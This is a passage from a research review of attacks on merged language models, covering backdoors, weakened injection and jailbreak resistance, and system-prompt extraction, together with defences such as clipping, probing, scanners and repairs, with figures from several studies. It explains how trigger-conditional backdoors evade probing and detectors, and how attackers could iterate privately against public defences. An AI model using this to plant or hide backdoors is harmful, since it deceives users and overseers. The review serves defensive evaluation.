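because *u*₀ is one of the uploads that a knowing attacker could choose. If a defence cuts an older attack from 99% to 5%, a knowing attacker will succeed at least 5% of the time and perhaps far more often. If the older attack still succeeds 98% of the time, nobody needs to design a better one. Failures without adaptation are therefore strong evidence against a defence, while successes without adaptation are weak evidence for it.

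### Norm clipping

*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against a single malicious contribution to a merged Llama-3-8B model. The tests covered four kinds of harm: a backdoor, weaker resistance to prompt injection, weaker resistance to jailbreaks, and a tendency to reveal the system prompt (a developer's hidden instructions). In all but one of these tests, the attack was not adapted to the defence.

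Norm clipping shortens any task vector longer than a limit *C*. Its usual form is

$$\tau_{\text{clipped}} = \tau \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert\tau\rVert}\right)$$

If *C* is 1, clipping halves a task vector of length 2 and leaves one of length 0.8 unchanged. Merging the halved vector at a coefficient of 0.3 is the same as merging the original at 0.15, so clipping in effect automatically gives longer vectors smaller coefficients.

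Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate followed by the merged model's utility. Utility is an average ratio across ordinary tasks, so only differences between the figures matter here. The last row gives ranges because Zhang, He and colleagues tested prompts similar to the attacker's training examples separately from unfamiliar ones.

| Clipping limit | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | System prompt extraction |
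|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% / 132% | 49% / 133% | 69.8% / 128% | 78% / 129% |
| 1.5 | 80% / 130% | 45.3% / 128% | 46.5% / 117% | 67.7% / 126% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% / 123% | 44% / 128% | 40.3% / 115% | 68.3% / 126% |
| 0.5 | 0% / 112% | 36.7% / 121% | 29.5% / 114% | 66% / 112% |
| No malicious model, no clipping | 0% / 123% | 33–34% / 123% | 3–18.3% / 123% | 6–9% / 123% |

Zhang, He and colleagues call the loss of utility from clipping "prohibitive", because stopping the backdoor lowers utility from 132% to 112%. The clean merge's 123% is a better baseline for deciding whether to clip, because the 132% comes from a merge that contains the backdoor, and the malicious upload happened to make that merge more useful than the clean one. Measured against the clean merge, a limit of 1.0 loses no utility, though the backdoor still works 40.5% of the time. A limit of 0.5 stops the backdoor but lowers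 utility by 11 points, or about 9% of the clean merge's utility. That is a large loss, but many people who can't vouch for a contributor would accept it.

At the tightest limit, clipping removed most of the harm that the upload added through prompt injection, although the paper describes this attack as largely unaffected by clipping. The attack succeeded 36.7% of the time, only about 3 points above the rate for the clean merge, and utility was just 2 points lower. Clipping did fail against system prompt extraction, which still succeeded 66% of the time.

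The comparison lacks a clean merge clipped at the same limits, which would show how much utility the defence loses when there is no attack. This loss matters because someone who doesn't know which contributor is malicious has to clip every merge, including the honest ones. The 0% is also only a lower bound, because the attacker ignored clipping. A contributor who expected a limit could train the upload to work within it.

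### Cleaning and scanning the upload

Fine-tuning the malicious model on clean instructions before merging it hardly affected the backdoor, which still worked on 98.3% of attempts. More passes over the data didn't help. The jailbreak success rate fell from 69.8% to 58.3%.

Zhang, He and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, in this case a smaller Llama model. It cut the backdoor's success rate to 59.8% and kept utility at 130%, but lowered the other three rates by only about 4 points each. Pruning the weights that seemed most responsible for the harm reduced prompt injection to 45% and jailbreaks to 63%. They say that pruning reduced the rates "only slightly". That is true of those two, but system prompt extraction fell from 78% to 37.3%. None of these rates is low enough to make the merge safe, and the attacker hadn't prepared for any of the three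 defences.

Comparing task vectors with one another did no better. The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they are at right angles. In the jailbreak test, the malicious vector's average distance from the others was 0.9634, and the honest vectors' averages ranged from 0.9625 to 0.9798. Every vector was, on average, nearly at right angles to the others, so the malicious one didn't stand out.

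BAIT, the scanner that searches for an attacker's fixed output, gave the backdoor's target a score of 0.38, below the 0.85 needed to raise an alarm. This is a more serious failure than missing a backdoor that switches off refusals, because this backdoor had a fixed output for BAIT to find. The attack wasn't designed to evade BAIT, but Zhang, He and colleagues think that training the backdoor to survive many different merges also weakened the statistical pattern BAIT looks for. If they are right, BAIT's excellent results on ordinary backdoored models may be a poor guide to how well it detects backdoors made for merging.

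Other defences act while the merged model is running. Two of these were tested by the developers of a 2025 backdoor attack, which was designed to survive merging in language models and which Chen and colleagues later adapted as a baseline for SMOKE. Having another model paraphrase every input cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 38% and 45%. The second defence replaces suspicious output tokens with those of a trusted reference model. It stopped the attack completely when the backdoor produced a fixed phrase, but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 74–85% to 57–65%. When the backdoor produced a wrong class label instead, the attack still worked about 70% of the time. A third defence, fine-tuning the merged model on clean examples and then pruning it, left the success rate at 100%. The attack was not designed to evade any of the three defences, so the one success, against the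 fixed phrase, is only weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows about them.

### Probing for harm

The simplest defence, probing models with attack prompts, did much better at first. Zhang, He and colleagues imagined a cautious defender who tests the uploaded model before the merge and the merged model afterwards, and rejects either one if it complies too often. They even gave this defender the prompts they used to measure the attack. Probing works in this case because anyone can trigger the harmful behaviour, including a tester.

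They then adapted the attack to the defence by making the harm depend on a trigger. Without the trigger, the success rates of prompt injection, jailbreaks and system prompt extraction stayed within 3.5 points of those for clean models, both before and after merging. With the trigger, the success rates stayed within 4.3 points of the original attack's. The conditional version also evaded BAIT. This is the clearest result for a defence-aware attack on merged chat models, and the attack defeats a static test at both stages.

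Probing still limits what an attacker can do. An upload that weakens resistance to jailbreaks only when a trigger is present helps only people who know the trigger, rather than everyone who wants harmful answers. This restriction matters less for prompt injection, because the attacker writes the injected text and can include the trigger.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a related defence, CHORUS, in a setting where participants train together without a central server and repeatedly exchange LoRA adapters with their neighbours. CHORUS tests each received adapter on specially designed prompts instead of comparing it with other adapters. The main attacker discards every adapter it receives, to avoid diluting its own backdoor. In a further test, the attacker merged and screened adapters as an honest participant would, which makes its own adapters look more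 normal, and this didn't weaken CHORUS. The result is encouraging, but it isn't a full test against an attacker who knows the defence, because this attacker adapted to defences that look for statistical oddities and not to CHORUS's prompts.

### A dormant backdoor against detection, averaging and repair

Chen and colleagues tried two detectors, BEAT and ConfGuard, on SMOKE's dormant models before and after merging. The attacker did not know about either detector. BEAT attaches a suspicious input to a harmful probe and checks how much the model's response to the probe changes. ConfGuard looks for runs of tokens to which the model gives unusually high probability.

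| Model | BEAT, AUC before merging | BEAT, AUC after | ConfGuard, F1 before merging | ConfGuard, F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.87 |

ConfGuard's results after merging are less impressive than BEAT's. If half the inputs contain the trigger, a detector that flags every input has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which already gives an F1 of 0.67.

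Averaging, the defence that Arora and colleagues proposed, worked only in larger merges. Chen and colleagues merged *N* Qwen models, each with a coefficient of 1/*N*, and measured the attack's success rate when the trigger was present. They also merged the same numbers of models with every coefficient set to 1.0.

| Models merged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 1/*N* | 91.7% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
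| Coefficient 1.0 | 95.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 93.3% |

Adding honest models did almost nothing at full strength, so the protection came from the smaller coefficients. The sharp drop between three and four models also fits the threshold explanation, since a coefficient of 0.33 leaves enough of the malicious task vector to cross the edge of the safe region and 0.25 usually doesn't. But the attacker hadn't prepared for small coefficients. Chen and colleagues suggest that strengthening the parts of the upload that matter most to the backdoor could help the backdoor survive them, so the 0% for six and seven models may not hold against an attacker who does this.

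They also tried three repairs on a merge of the dormant Qwen model with one coding model: light pruning, safety fine-tuning and CROW. CROW, a published method for removing backdoors, trains a model to keep its internal activations consistent from layer to layer when something disturbs the input. The table gives the success rate with the trigger for merges made with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, in that order.

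| Repair | Upload repaired, then merged | Merged, then repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8%, 95.0%, 95.0% | 95.8%, 95.0%, 95.0% |
| Pruning | 0%, 0%, 0% | 25.0%, 81.7%, 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.2%, 94.2%, 95.0% | 25.0%, 20.0%, 3.3% |
| CROW | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 89.2%, 0% |

Pruning and CROW worked when applied to the uploaded model but mostly failed on the finished TIES merge, while fine-tuning helped only after the merge. Pruning the upload and then fine-tuning the merged model might be a good combination, but nobody has tested it. These successes come from one pair of models and an attacker who didn't plan for the repairs. Pruning didn't work against the backdoor designed to survive merging, so someone who doesn't know which kind of backdoor an upload contains can't rely on pruning.

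### Why safety-aware merging failed against TrojanMerge

Li, Zhang and colleagues tried to merge a pair of their altered models with Hammoud and colleagues' method, which uses safety data to choose the coefficients. The optimisation gave nearly all the weight to one model. They conclude that the method fails to produce a balanced and safe merge, and present this as evidence that their attack resists it.

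Although the merge failed, it is at least as plausible that the method prevented most of the harm. The paper reports no attack success rate for the result, but its other experiments suggest what the rate might be. When the two altered Mistral models were given weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged model answered 84.8% of harmful requests. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it answered 46.9%, and each altered model alone answered 23% to 26%. An optimiser that moves toward a single model therefore moves away from the dangerous combination, though the merge fails because it loses the second model's skill. The failure would also be a useful warning to the person merging the models that two supposedly safe models can't be combined safely.

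The attack wasn't designed to evade this defence. An attacker who knew about it could make the harm depend on a trigger, as Zhang, He and colleagues did against probing.

### Defences that have not met a knowing attacker

Researchers have tested a few other defences against attackers who knew how they worked. Li, Arora and colleagues tested module switching against an attacker who knew the switching pattern, but they changed the pattern before measuring the result. The evaluation of *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) included an attacker who knew its objective, but only for image generators. Attacks have also weakened protections that developers add before release. MergeGuard held merged accuracy to 40.3% until Chen, Tsai and colleagues attacked it themselves and recovered 64.6%, more than half of the accuracy it had removed. Guo and colleagues largely undid two other protections, PaRaMS and Merge-Lock.

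No comparable test appears to exist for most of the merge rules and repairs that protect refusals or weaken backdoors. The table lists the closest test for each.

| Defence | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Safety data in the choice of coefficients | TrojanMerge, which was not designed around it |
| MergeAlign | General safety tests |
| LED-Merging | Fixed harmful prompts |
| AlignMerge | Toxicity tests and a language-model judge |
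| SubSafe-Merge | Models uncensored by other methods, one of which it missed |
| Defence-Aware Merging (DAM) | BadMerging, which is older than DAM |
| Subtracting an estimated backdoor | BadMerging and simple fixed triggers |
| RESTA, SafeMERGE, subspace-oriented fusion | Accidental damage from fine-tuning |
| Safe LoRA | Accidental damage and deliberately harmful fine-tuning |
| EnchTable | Jailbreaks of the repaired model, including one search |

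A defence-aware test would adapt the contributed weights to the repair that someone will apply later. EnchTable's jailbreak search adapts only the prompts, so it doesn't count as one. Yang and colleagues come closer by testing DAM against BadMerging, but BadMerging is an older attack, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing older attacks to test a defence.

SubSafe-Merge looks weakest, because it failed against an ordinary uncensored model whose developer wasn't trying to evade any defence. Several of the other defences depend on public models or public data, so an attacker could run the whole defence privately, keep changing a model until it passed, and then upload it. Making a safety vector from private data would make this harder, but only if vectors made from different data differ enough that attackers couldn't test against one of their own.

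Researchers could fill many of these gaps with little compute. Training SMOKE took between 52 and 100 minutes on four large GPUs, depending on the model. An attack that also simulated a repair such as SafeMERGE would take longer, but a university laboratory could probably still run it.

### What favours the defender

A malicious contributor has to publish the weights before the merger chooses the other models, the merge rule and the coefficients. The merger can keep those choices private or change them later, whereas in most security problems the attacker sees the finished defence before choosing an attack. RogueMerge and SMOKE reduce the merger's advantage by training the upload to work across many possible merges, but some choices still make an attack much less likely to succeed.

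**Coefficients.** A lower merging coefficient helps against some attacks. Under TrojanMerge, Llama 3's harmful response rate was 81.4% when the merger applied the combined task vectors at full strength and 20.0% at a strength of 0.4. In a two-model Qwen merge, however, SMOKE succeeded at least 91.7% of the time at every coefficient tested from 0.4 to 1.4, and RogueMerge remained effective from 0.25 to 0.4. No single coefficient is safe against all three attacks. Very low coefficients also weaken the skill that the merger wanted.

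Adding another honest model to a merge can disrupt a backdoor even when the attack was designed to survive merging. Chen and colleagues converted the 2025 backdoor into one that switches off refusals, without trying to hide it before the merge. When they used task arithmetic to merge the backdoored model with one honest model, the backdoor worked on 93.3% of triggered requests to Llama and 86.7% to Gemma. Adding a second honest model cut those rates to 6.7% and 0.8%. But TIES merges of the same three models still complied with 91.7% of triggered requests for both Llama and Gemma, so the benefit depends on the merge rule. The attack was not tailored to a particular merge, and an attacker might do better by supplying more than one of the models.

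**Combined checks.** Adding a second check may not make a malicious upload any harder to design. Two checks that each miss 10% of malicious uploads independently will together miss 1%, but only if attackers don't design their uploads to evade them. Zhang, He and colleagues' conditional attack evaded both probing and BAIT because neither can easily find an unknown trigger. Tramèr and colleagues found that a complicated defence often depends on one or two parts, and that attacking those is enough to defeat it. People who merge models should therefore combine checks that fail for different reasons. Pruning the upload, keeping its coefficient low and testing the finished merge would be a better combination than three scanners that all search for a trigger.

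Whoever merges the models can test the result before anyone else uses it, and the test reveals more when a better judge scores the answers. When scored by keyword matching, the Gemma models that Chen and colleagues merged using TIES complied with about 4% of harmful requests that had no trigger. When GPT-5.4 judged the answers, the figure was 32% to 33%. An ordinary static test scored by GPT-5.4 would have given good reason to reject those merges. It would not have helped with the Qwen merges, which looked safe under either scoring method.

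For a merge like Qwen's, the merger's best remaining chance to detect the backdoor comes after deployment. An attacker who wants to use the backdoor on someone else's service must eventually send the trigger, so BEAT can check an input that a tester doesn't have. Anyone hosting a merged model could run BEAT on incoming requests and block those it flags. SMOKE's attacker knew nothing about BEAT, so BEAT's near-perfect scores could fall against a backdoor designed to evade it. Monitoring also doesn't cover copies that other people have downloaded and run privately.
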